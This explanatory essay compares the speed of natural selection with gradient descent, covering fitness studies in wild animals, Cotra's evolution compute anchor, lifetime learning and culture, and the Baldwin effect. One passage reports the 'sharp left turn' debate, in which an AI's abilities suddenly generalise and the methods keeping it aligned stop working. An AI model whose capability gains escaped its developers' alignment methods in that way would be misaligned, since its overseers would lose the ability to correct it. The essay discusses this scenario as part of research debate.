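Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, estimated the genetic variance in fitness in 19 populations of 15 species. Field researchers had followed these populations for 11 to 63 years and recorded family relationships and lifetime numbers of offspring for about 250,000 animals. If the relatives of animals with many offspring also tend to have many, beyond what shared mothers and good years can explain, part of the variation in offspring number is genetic.

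The average variance was 0.185, with a 95% interval from 0.088 to 0.303. Selection would therefore raise mean fitness by about 18.5% per generation if nothing opposed it. The median was 0.10, and estimates for single populations ranged from 0.003 to 0.497. Only about half of the populations showed clear evidence of a variance above zero. The average was still twice that of earlier studies, and more than four times the variance of 0.04 used in the estimate of 600 bits per generation.

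Only about 3% of the total variation in fitness was additive genetic variance. Most of the rest came from luck and circumstances, such as whether a chick survived its first winter. An individual's fitness is therefore a very noisy measure of how good its genome is, even in populations where selection is fast.

Other results are mixed. Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022) analysed 28 years of data on about 6,000 common terns in *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*. They found almost no additive genetic variance in lifetime fitness, but the estimate was highly uncertain. *Lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated* estimates that lifetime breeding success is 25% heritable in female baboons in Kenya. But the baboons' traits changed more slowly than that heritability predicted, either because the environment masked the genetic change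 or because social effects had inflated the estimate.

### Why the predicted gains need not appear

If mean fitness in a stable population rose by 10% in each of ten generations, mean fitness would end up 2.6 times as high and the population would be nearly 190 times as large. None of the 19 populations grew like this.

Bonnet and colleagues conclude that other processes cancelled the gains. New mutations are more often harmful than helpful, immigrants may bring in genes that suit other places, and the environment may get worse. Crowding can have the same effect, because a gene that helps a bird win a territory doesn't create more territories. Without selection, these populations would presumably have grown more slowly or shrunk, so their steady numbers are compatible with rapid adaptation but don't confirm it.

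Traits can also change steadily without any lasting improvement. Suppose the best beak length increases by 0.1 standard deviations per generation, and selection closes a fifth of the gap between the average and best lengths each generation. The population falls behind until the gap is 0.5 standard deviations, then evolves at 0.1 haldanes without getting any closer to the best length. A biologist measuring beak length would see rapid evolution even though the beaks were not becoming better suited to the food.

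*Fluctuating selection* argues that the best value for most traits moves very slowly over long periods, which would explain why changes do not accumulate in the fossil record. If so, the long-term rate in haldanes mainly measures how fast the environment changes, and a population may be able to evolve thousands of times faster.

Machine learning researchers can avoid this problem by testing old and new versions of a model on the same data. Lenski's freezer allows the same kind of comparison, because researchers can revive the ancestor and test it in the original medium. Stored seeds allow a similar test for plants. *A resurrection study reveals rapid adaptive evolution within populations* compares plants of an invasive species from 1994 and 2005 and reports rates of about 0.01 to 0.13 haldanes. No such test exists for most wild animals, so measured progress combines the effects of selection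 with those of changes in the population's environment.

### Bacterial fitness and training curves

The bacteria's fitness curve is the closest biological equivalent to a training curve, because their environment stays constant and researchers measure their fitness against a fixed reference. Both curves flatten over time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, gradient descent gained only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy between updates 2,000 and 40,000. According to the power law, the bacteria's fitness was 1.26 after 2,000 generations and 1.66 after 40,000.

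These numbers don't show that the bacteria kept improving for longer. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, whereas relative fitness has no known ceiling. The shape of a curve also depends on the scale. If biologists reported the square of fitness, the exponent in the power law would double from 0.095 to 0.19 with no change in the bacteria. The network also began with random weights, while the bacteria began with a genome shaped by billions of years of evolution.

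Steps per day are easy to compare. At 6.6 generations per day, a generation takes about 13,000 seconds, enough time for 1,300 gradient descent updates of 10 seconds each. Comparing progress would require a task that both processes perform, but gradient descent cannot improve a cell without a formula for its growth. Simulated organisms come closer to providing such a task, because a programmer knows the rules of their world. Wiser (2015) found that fitness also follows a power law in Avida, a system in which self-copying computer programs mutate and compete. But these programs consist of discrete instructions, so they have no gradient either.

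The number of parameters is also hard to determine. Hinton's argument requires this number, and Whitelam's formula requires the curvature of fitness along the parameters. *E. coli* has about 4.6 million DNA bases, but changes to many of them have no noticeable effect on growth in Lenski's flasks. For wild animals, the estimates of Bonnet and colleagues combine the effects of all genes into a single variance, which could come from a few genes with large effects or thousands with small ones. A gain of 18.5% per generation could therefore be close to the best possible for search without gradients or far below it.

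## Counting the computation done by evolution and by a training run

Studies of living populations measure small changes, such as faster growth in a flask, rather than the evolution of something as complex as a brain. Another approach is to add up all the computation evolution used to produce human intelligence. One estimate is that all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons have performed about 10^41 FLOP, about 200 trillion times the computation in the largest known training run.

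### The evolution anchor

The estimate comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra wanted to forecast when someone could afford to train it. No one knew how much computation that would take, so she worked out six biological comparisons, or anchors. The evolution anchor assumes that developers would need about as much computation as all animal brains performed on the way to modern humans:

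10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

The first number is the time since animals split from other organisms, about 600 million years, rounded to a power of ten. The other two describe nematodes, tiny worms that number between 10^20 and 10^22 today. One well-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and Cotra assumes that a computer would need 10,000 FLOP per second to do the same work as those neurons.

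Large brains add little to the total. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, so today's 7 billion people together perform roughly as much computation as the nematodes. But *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) puts the human population before agriculture at fewer than 10 million, and that many brains would have performed about a thousandth as much computation as the nematodes.

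If the average worm lives for 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, the total is 10^31 lives, or evaluations, at 10^10 FLOP each.

Nearly all of those lives belonged to species that were not human ancestors, and a worm's death changes gene frequencies only in its own species. If the ancestral species typically had 10^12 members, the human line would account for only 10^32 FLOP. One can still argue for counting the other species, because no one could have known in advance which line would lead to humans, and because those species shaped the human line as rivals, prey and parasites.

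### The largest training runs

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The quotient is

10^41 / (5 × 10^26) = 2 × 10^14

At Cotra's average rate of 10^25 FLOP per second, the world's animals would take 50 seconds to perform as much computation as Grok 4's training run.

Grok 4 already had the largest known training run in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked whether any run would reach 10^27 FLOP by June 2027. Companies often keep these figures secret, so a larger run may already exist. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known data center has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, the data center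 could complete 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times as much as Grok 4's training run.

The final run is also only part of the computation used to develop a model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final run was smaller. Even if experiments and failed attempts took 100 times as much computation as the Grok 4 run, the quotient would still be about 2 trillion.

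Training computation has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, a run would reach 10^41 FLOP about 20 years after Grok 4. But the cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold per year, and another 20 years of such increases would multiply it by almost 100 billion, so the growth in computation will have to slow long before then.

### Why the quotient is not a speed ratio

Dividing evolution's total computation by the training run's gives a speed ratio per FLOP only if both processes achieved the same result and neither wasted more computation than the other.

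Evolution used much more computation than it needed to. The number of worms depends on food and space, and ten times as many worms perform ten times as much computation without evolving ten times as fast. Under the standard formula, a useful mutation even takes slightly longer to spread through a larger population. Cotra thinks natural populations were probably far too large to be computationally efficient.

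Evolution produced millions of species, with immune systems, digestion and bodies that repair themselves, whereas a training run produces one model. A language model also learns from text that people wrote and uses an architecture that engineers designed, and the 5 × 10^26 FLOP does not include the computation in those people's brains.

If only a millionth of evolution's computation was necessary for the abilities that a model and a human share, the ratio would fall from 200 trillion to 200 million. No one knows the right fraction, so the ratio gives little idea of how large gradient descent's advantage is.

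There is better evidence that gradient descent has some advantage over evolution. Cotra cites AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game StarCraft II with about 10^23 FLOP. By her count, evolution did that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If gradient descent were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. Cotra concludes that machine learning has reproduced some abilities that evolution favoured, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with vastly less computation.

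### The cost of an environment

Cotra's total covers only neurons. Sempere objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that a simulation of evolution would also have to compute the environment the neurons respond to. A program that learns Go, for example, needs a simulated board as well as a network. The possible environments Sempere considers range from the video game Minecraft, which takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, to a planet as large and complex as Earth.

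Ahuja and Schmidt (2024), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimate that accounting for this objection adds 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible beside 10^41. The lower figure is for running one copy of Minecraft for 10^16 seconds, but 10^21 animals could hardly share one such world. If each animal had its own copy, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times Cotra's estimate. Simulating the environment adds little to the total only if it takes much less than 10^4 FLOP per second for each animal, the amount Cotra assumes for the animal's neurons.

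At the other extreme, Ahuja and Schmidt cite a blogger's estimate of 10^60 FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Shulman and Bostrom consider this much detail unnecessary. They expect an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better than a copy of nature, and they think testing an organism's abilities could take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime. AI programs already learn in simple games and symbolic worlds. A sceptic can reply that no one has evolved general intelligence in such a world, so the simplest adequate environment is still unknown. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to identify this environment and made little progress.

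This correction applies to the computation needed to repeat evolution on a computer. It doesn't change how much computation nervous systems performed, because evolution took place in the physical world and didn't have to simulate it. Someone replying to Sempere's post adds that the omission hardly affects the forecast, since no one will ever use anything close to 10^41 FLOP.

### Limits from energy

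The energy available to evolution also limits how much computation it could have done. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, a minimum called the Landauer limit. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, enough to erase about 6 × 10^53 bits in 10^16 seconds. Ege Erdil applied the same principle, made large deductions for the inefficiency of brains and for sunlight that never powered evolution, and arrived at an upper limit of 10^45 FLOP.

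Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the rates at which a human brain and a whole human body turn energy into computation, and got upper limits of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP. They prefer the lower limit to Cotra's 10^41, and consider even that conservative because they expect most organisms to be less efficient than humans.

However, these limits can't follow from the total sunlight alone. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so by Cotra's estimate it performs about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, all the sunlight over 10^16 seconds could power almost 10^47 FLOP. A limit of 6 × 10^40 FLOP therefore requires also assuming that less than a millionth of the energy went into computation.

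Cotra's figure passes the same check. At the efficiency of a human brain, 10^25 FLOP per second would take 2 × 10^11 watts, or about a millionth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Worms may be much less efficient than human brains, but this leaves a large margin.

### How far engineers could improve on natural selection

In an earlier count, Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second with a very simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. The most detailed models take up to 10,000 times more than the electrically realistic one.

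They expressed the result as the speed a computer would need to replay a billion years of evolution in one year, between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second. The lower end looks too low, because their own figures for the most abstract neuron models give about 10^34. With the simple model, at 1,000 FLOP per second per neuron, the total over a billion years is about 3 × 10^44 FLOP, or 3,000 times Cotra's estimate. Counting more neurons accounts for a factor of about 30, assuming more computation per neuron for another 30, and using a longer period for 3.

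These totals describe evolution with all its inefficiencies, and an engineer could avoid many of them:

- Natural selection rewards intelligence only when the benefits exceed the costs, such as a hungrier brain and a longer childhood.
- Much of its effort goes into other traits, including the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations.
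- A population can get stuck on a minor peak of fitness, whereas an engineer could provide a smooth series of harder and harder intelligence tests.

Cotra adds that natural fitness is a very noisy signal, as the studies of wild animals confirm, and that an artificial test could be much less noisy.

Shulman and Bostrom could not find a sound basis for estimating the total saving, and suggest that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Reducing Cotra's figure by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10^36 FLOP, far more than any computer could perform. Reducing it by 10 leaves 10^31 FLOP, about 20,000 times the Grok 4 run, and reducing it by 25 leaves 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about ten seconds. The uncertainty about how much computation evolution needed is therefore larger than the gap in computation between evolution and the largest training run.

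### The observation selection effect

Even 10^41 FLOP may have been enough to produce intelligence only because Earth was lucky. If intelligence evolves on just one in a trillion planets like Earth, everyone who asks how it evolved will still live on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, so the existence of humans may not be evidence that evolution can reliably produce them.

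Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Every member of that group comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, however rare such planets are, so human existence is no evidence of how likely evolution was to succeed. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also favour hypotheses in which more observers exist.

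If a coin toss creates ten people on heads and a thousand on tails, the Self-Sampling Assumption gives each of those people even odds of heads or tails, without further information. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. By the Self-Indication Assumption's reasoning, intelligence is also very unlikely to be extremely hard to evolve, because easy evolution would produce many more observers. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

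Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, estimates of how likely intelligence was to evolve depend more on evidence from biology. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. The selection effect guarantees only one successful line, so these parallel cases suggest that the path from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals was not extremely improbable. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so an improbable step could still have come before it. One could also lie between a crow's abilities and a human's.

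The timing of human evolution suggests that Earth's history probably doesn't contain dozens of hard steps, meaning steps that would typically take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. On the rare planets that complete n hard steps in time, the chance that they finish within the first fraction x of that period is x^n. Humans appeared after about 80% of Earth's habitable period. The chance of finishing that early is 0.8^7, or 21%, with seven hard steps and about 1% with 20. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since the human line split from that of chimpanzees.

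Erdil's correction for luck, as Ahuja and Schmidt report it, raises the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude. An increase that large would cover a million separate reruns of evolution, if each had a one-in-a-million chance of success. One long run could need much less computation, because Shulman and Bostrom note that the chance of completing n hard steps is proportional to the nth power of the time available. With three hard steps, a run 100 times as long would have roughly a million times the chance of success and would use about 100 times the computation.

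The table divides each estimate by the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4.

| Estimate for evolution | FLOP | Quotient |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, efficiency of the human body | 2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^13 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's neurons, simple model | 3 × 10^44 | 6 × 10^17 |
| Erdil, limit from energy | 10^45 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Cotra's figure with Erdil's largest correction for luck | 10^47 | 2 × 10^20 |
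| Cotra's figure with one copy of Minecraft per animal | 5 × 10^48 | 10^22 |
| Cotra's figure with a saving of 10 orders of magnitude | 10^31 | 20,000 |

### Later judgements of the anchor

Cotra gave the evolution anchor, one of six, a weight of 10% in her forecast and said she had spent less time on it than on any other. She thought there were good reasons to lower the estimate of 10^41, since engineers could improve on natural selection, but she kept it partly to make up for anything she had missed. For example, simulating the DNA of the earliest animals might take more computation than simulating their few neurons.

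The anchor served mainly as a soft upper limit. Cotra thought there was about a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need more computation than the anchor. She could see a case for 25%, but not for 50% or more. Sempere also accepts that a process with as much computation as evolution would probably produce human-level intelligence, and disputes only the estimate of how much computation evolution used.

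Ahuja and Schmidt collected other criticisms. Jennifer Lin argued that Cotra had left out the search for an architecture, since a rerun of evolution would need a space of possible brains at least as rich as the one evolution explored. Marius Hobbhahn thought the anchor deserved a weight of only 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method of biological anchors because he expected new kinds of AI to make such calculations irrelevant.

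In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra's original forecast centred on the 2050s, which Alexander no longer considers plausible, and Cotra herself had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. Alexander finds that the evolution anchor had little to do with the error. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and removing them barely changes the forecast. (The review gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is Erdil's upper limit and not Cotra's estimate.)

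The main error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra had assumed an improvement of about 30% per year, based largely on one study of image recognition. Later data from Epoch AI put it at about 200%, which means that each year the same result takes a third as much computation as the year before. Over six years, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 700. Any speed ratio per FLOP between gradient descent and evolution would rise by the same factor over that time, so the ratio has to be stated with the year it applies to as well as its unit.

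## Learning within a lifetime as a third process

The ratios so far compare natural selection with gradient descent as if they did the same job. Gradient descent adjusts the network that performs the task, whereas selection adjusts a genome, which specifies how a brain grows and learns. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked why people compare the two. Selection shaped the brain's architecture, its initial connections and the rules by which experience changes them. In AI, engineers choose the architecture, the initial values and the learning rule, which is gradient descent. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to the learning in one animal's brain during its life.

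### Too many connections for a genome to list

According to *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025), the human brain has about 86 billion neurons and nearly 10^14 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. To compare this with the genome's limit of 6 billion bits, *Lost in translation* generously assumes that all the DNA describes only the brain and that each synapse takes only one bit. Even then, the genome has only one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

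A complete wiring list would need about 36 bits per synapse, rather than one, to identify which of the brain's 86 billion neurons is at the other end. The list would therefore need about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives a similar mismatch of at least six orders of magnitude.

A genome can hold the full wiring diagram of a small nervous system. *A critique of pure learning* gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, wired in largely the same way in every member of an inbred strain. Specifying which of the 302 neurons a synapse connects to takes about 8 bits, so specifying this for every synapse takes about 58,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

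In larger brains, the genome has to supply rules for growth. For example, neurons of one type might connect to any neuron that carries a matching molecule, so that a single rule creates millions of synapses. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) studies how a compact genome can produce circuits that work at birth or soon after. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a model in which a small network represents the genome and generates all the weights of a larger network.

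Selection does not leave everything to learning, even though space in the genome is limited. A spider can build a web soon after birth, and *A critique of pure learning* argues that most animals rely heavily on innate abilities. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who answered CuriousApe11, thinks evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. He notes that others, such as the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, consider learning within a lifetime less important. Compact rules could produce either a web-building circuit or a general learner, so the size of the genome does not settle this dispute.

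The estimated speed ratio depends on whether the parameters being counted are synapses or DNA bases. If search without gradients is slower by a factor equal to the number of parameters, as Hinton argued, that factor is 10^14 for synapses but at most 3 billion for DNA bases.

### Two brain updates a second

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope estimated how much faster brains learn than genomes evolve. Pope assumed that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, and calculated that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates (more precisely, 1.26 billion) in the time selection takes one step.

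The rate of two updates per second is a guess, which Pope calls conservative. Brains don't update all their synapses at once on a clock, so there is no natural way to count updates. At 20 updates per second, the total would be ten times higher. At two per second, counting only the 16 waking hours of each day would make it a third lower.

By this count, a brain also makes more updates than gradient descent in the same time, about 20 for each update of a training run that takes 10 seconds per update. But one update to a large language model can use 94 million tokens, while a person listening to speech hears about one word in the half second that a brain update takes.

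Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, but humans pass on some of their knowledge through culture. Pope supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns becomes a lasting part of the culture. This leaves the equivalent of about 126,000 brain updates per generation, so Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

That conclusion assumes that a brain update adds as much information as a generation of selection. If each update instead adds one bit, culture is 126,000 times faster than selection under Worden's limit of 1 bit per generation. It is only 210 times faster if selection adds 600 bits per generation, and 13 times faster if selection adds MacKay's figure of 10,000. Neither the one bit per update nor the one part in 10,000 comes from a measurement.

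Pope uses the estimate to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly by evolutionary standards. Brains had always learned much faster than genomes evolved, but each generation had to start almost from scratch. Once culture let knowledge accumulate across generations, progress could continue at the speed at which brains learn.

Some AI researchers see this history as a warning of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that kept it aligned with human intentions stop working. Pope argues that human evolution is no evidence for such a jump, because AI developers use most of their computation on a single large training run and keep what the system learns. To recreate the human situation, they would need an inner learning process with about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer one. In a nested training experiment that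 Pope cites, the inner process used only 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Pope still thinks progress could be very fast if AI systems did AI research or collected their own training data.

### Disputes about culture

Animals passed information between generations before human culture existed. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers pass on hormones and microbes, and beavers inherit dams. Some critics therefore doubt Pope's account of this history. They argue that if passing on more learning was so valuable, the ability to do so should have evolved long before humans.

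Pope replied that these older channels were already full, so the advantage they gave did not grow from one generation to the next. Suppose young birds learn 1,000 bits from their parents and can't learn more. After 100 generations, each bird still has 1,000 learned bits. If people instead keep everything they receive and add 10 bits per generation, they gain another 1,000 bits after 100 generations and 10,000 bits after 1,000 generations.

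The critics are not convinced that the channels were full, since a young animal may be able to observe far more than it can learn. They suggest that the decisive change could have been symbolic language, which makes better use of any channel, or the start of a second evolutionary process in which ideas compete. Pope's argument works only if the cause of the human jump is known, and they think no one understands the rise of culture well enough to identify it.

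Byrnes makes a related objection in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Knowledge can grow without limit only if people produce and share ideas, select the better ones and keep building on those. Byrnes thinks Pope's account covers the sharing but leaves out the selecting and building. An AI system that already absorbs human knowledge could therefore still make a large jump once it can judge new ideas and build on them.

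Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disputes the conclusion more directly in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He sees no reason why the inner process would need to be billions of times stronger, since being better at the relevant tasks might be enough. He adds that AI systems that do AI research would resemble humans who work out how to teach other humans. Many fast copies of a human-level researcher could speed up progress by orders of magnitude. Even if this took a few years, it would be abrupt compared with the centuries of industrial civilisation or the millennia of farming.

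Mowshowitz adds that evolution has to count as evidence of some kind, because if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would reasonably expect AI to develop more gradually too. Pope answers that such a history is nearly impossible given how optimisation works, and that the original argument ruled out only a jump with the same cause as the human one.

Pope and Mowshowitz agree that brains learn much faster than genomes evolve, but they disagree about whether AI development contains a similar gap between a fast process and a slow one. The figure of 1.2 billion cannot settle this because it applies only to biology.

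### Which part of AI corresponds to evolution?

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Jacob Buckman defends the comparison that CuriousApe11 questioned. Buckman pairs evolution with pretraining because both are slow and compress a huge amount of experience into a lasting form. Learning within a human lifetime then corresponds to in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a new task from instructions or examples in its input without changing its parameters. People and models can both learn a new task from a handful of examples, whereas gradient descent usually needs a large data set.

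In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities), Byrnes instead compares the genome to the program code that engineers write, and learning within a lifetime to training. Evolution has no counterpart in the training run, because the engineers take its place.

Byrnes argues that automated search works best for algorithms that take little computation to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. It suits learning algorithms less well, because they rest on fairly simple principles but take a lot of computation to run. An evolutionary search for a better learning algorithm has to train a new network for every candidate. If each test took as much computation as training Grok 4, testing 1,000 candidates would take 5 × 10^29 FLOP.

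The table shows the speed ratio for each pairing, on the unrealistic assumption that a training run and its biological counterpart achieve equally good results. The time and step figures are based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was trained with 350,000 updates in about 40 days, and the FLOP figures are based on Grok 4.

| Unit | Buckman: training compared with animal evolution | Byrnes: training compared with the first 20 years of a life |
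|---|---|---|
| Year | 5 billion | 180 |
| Step | 290 | 3,600 |
| FLOP | 200 trillion | 1/800 |

The evolutionary column uses 600 million years, Worden's 100 million generations and Cotra's 10^41 FLOP. The lifetime-learning column uses Pope's brain updates and Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for a human brain. At that rate, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 20 years. Gradient descent is therefore much faster than evolution per FLOP but slower than a brain.

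A brain's advantage over a language model is even larger per word than per FLOP. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day encounters about 220 million in 20 years, or one word for every 150,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a language model starts with random weights. If even a billionth of evolution's 10^41 FLOP counted towards the child's learning, the ratio of the child's FLOP to a language model's would rise from 1/800 to 200,000.

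Storage capacity fits Byrnes's pairing better. Buckman concedes that language models already have more parameters than the human genome could hold. At 3.6 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could store nearly 1,000 times as much as the genome and, if each synapse holds one bit, about a seventeenth as much as a brain. A reader of Buckman's essay replied that parameter counts are misleading because the part of the network that matters is probably much smaller.

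### How learning can guide evolution

Selection and learning also interact, because an animal's fitness depends partly on what it learns. In the 1890s the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed what is now called the Baldwin effect: learning could speed up evolution even if offspring never inherit what their parents learned. An animal with half of a useful instinct may survive by learning the other half, so the genes for the first half can spread.

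Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, tested the idea with a simple simulation. Each organism has 20 genes, and each gene controls one possible connection in a small neural network. A gene is 1 if the connection is present, 0 if it is absent, and "?" if the organism has to find the setting by trial and error. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible networks is useful, in effect the one with all 20 connections, and the others are all equally useless.

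Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the details. The population had 1,000 organisms and evolved for 50 generations. At the start, a quarter of the genes were 1, a quarter were 0 and half were "?". Each organism could make up to 1,000 random guesses at its undecided connections, and one that succeeded after i guesses had a fitness of

1 + 19 × (1000 − i) / 1000

All the others had a fitness of 1. An organism with even a single 0 could never succeed, which at the start ruled out all but about three in every 1,000. For organisms without a 0, the formula gives these results:

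| Undecided genes | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | 100% | 20 |

Without learning, fitness is flat except for a single spike. Learning adds a slope around the spike that selection can follow. In the simulation, the 0s soon disappeared, and after 50 generations about 55% of the genes were 1 and 45% were still undecided. The last few undecided genes changed slowly because organisms could learn those settings so quickly that going from five undecided genes to none raises fitness by only about 3%.

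Hinton and Nowlan concluded that a learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as producing a whole new organism. Their simulation created only 50,000 organisms, while there were about a million possible networks. But the first generation alone made almost a million guesses, about enough to try every network once. Learning therefore made evolution much faster per generation and per organism by moving most of the search into quick trials within each lifetime.

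Hinton and Nowlan also reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that even if one organism had the correct set of genes, mating would break it up. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, showed that this argument is wrong. In the model, an offspring takes the first part of its genes from one parent and the rest from the other. If one parent has the correct genes and the other's genes are random, the offspring has the correct genes with a probability of about 1 in 19. The correct parent has a fitness of 20 and so mates about 20 times, producing about 20/19 correct offspring on average. Because this is slightly more than one, the correct genes can spread.

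Santos and colleagues then ran the simulation 100 times without learning, and the correct genes reached fixation within 150 generations in 14 runs. This is close to the 13% chance that 150,000 random genomes would include the correct one, so the search was probably still almost blind until an organism happened to have the correct genome. Learning isn't essential in this model, but it makes success much more likely in a small population.

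Hinton and Nowlan cautioned that the Baldwin effect helps only when evolution would be difficult without it, and that biologists who think natural fitness landscapes already have smooth slopes have little reason to care about it. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) adds that later studies of the model mostly tracked the frequencies of the gene variants. The original proposal was about whether a learned behaviour eventually becomes innate, and the chance of fixation matters more for that question.

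### Selecting networks that learn quickly

Benjamin Midler and Alejandro Pan Vazquez combined selection with gradient descent in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. In their simulation, a network's genome is its full set of initial weights. In each generation, about 100 networks each trained for 100 passes through a small data set about plants and animals. A genetic algorithm then selected the three networks that performed best after training. The next generation started from randomly mutated copies of those three networks' initial weights, so no network inherited anything its parent had learned.

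After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the task before training, but they learned it about 11 times as fast as networks that had not evolved. They reached a set level of performance in 148 passes instead of 1,597. Evolving them had taken about 40 million passes, and each later training run saved only about 1,450, so evolution would reduce the total number of passes only after more than 27,000 such runs.

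The journal eLife published two reviews of the work in 2026. One reviewer found it implausible that evolution could pass on a whole set of network weights with any precision, which is the same problem as the one with the genome and the synapses. The reviewer also asked for a comparison with networks that repeatedly received a little training and some random noise but no selection. Without this comparison, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from selection.

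The other reviewer questioned whether the method was new. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms had already inherited a starting point for learning without inheriting what their parents learned. A 2020 method had also used an evolutionary algorithm to find initial weights that gradient descent could quickly improve. The reviewer also suspected that the results depended heavily on the settings. The networks had almost no success with 100 passes of training per generation, yet the evolved ones mastered the task with between 100 and 200 passes.

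Shuvaev and colleagues' model does compress a network's weights into a smaller genome, but according to the second reviewer, it applies selection to the weights after training, so offspring inherit some of what their parents learned. Living animals have a compact genome and offspring that must learn everything for themselves, and neither model has both.
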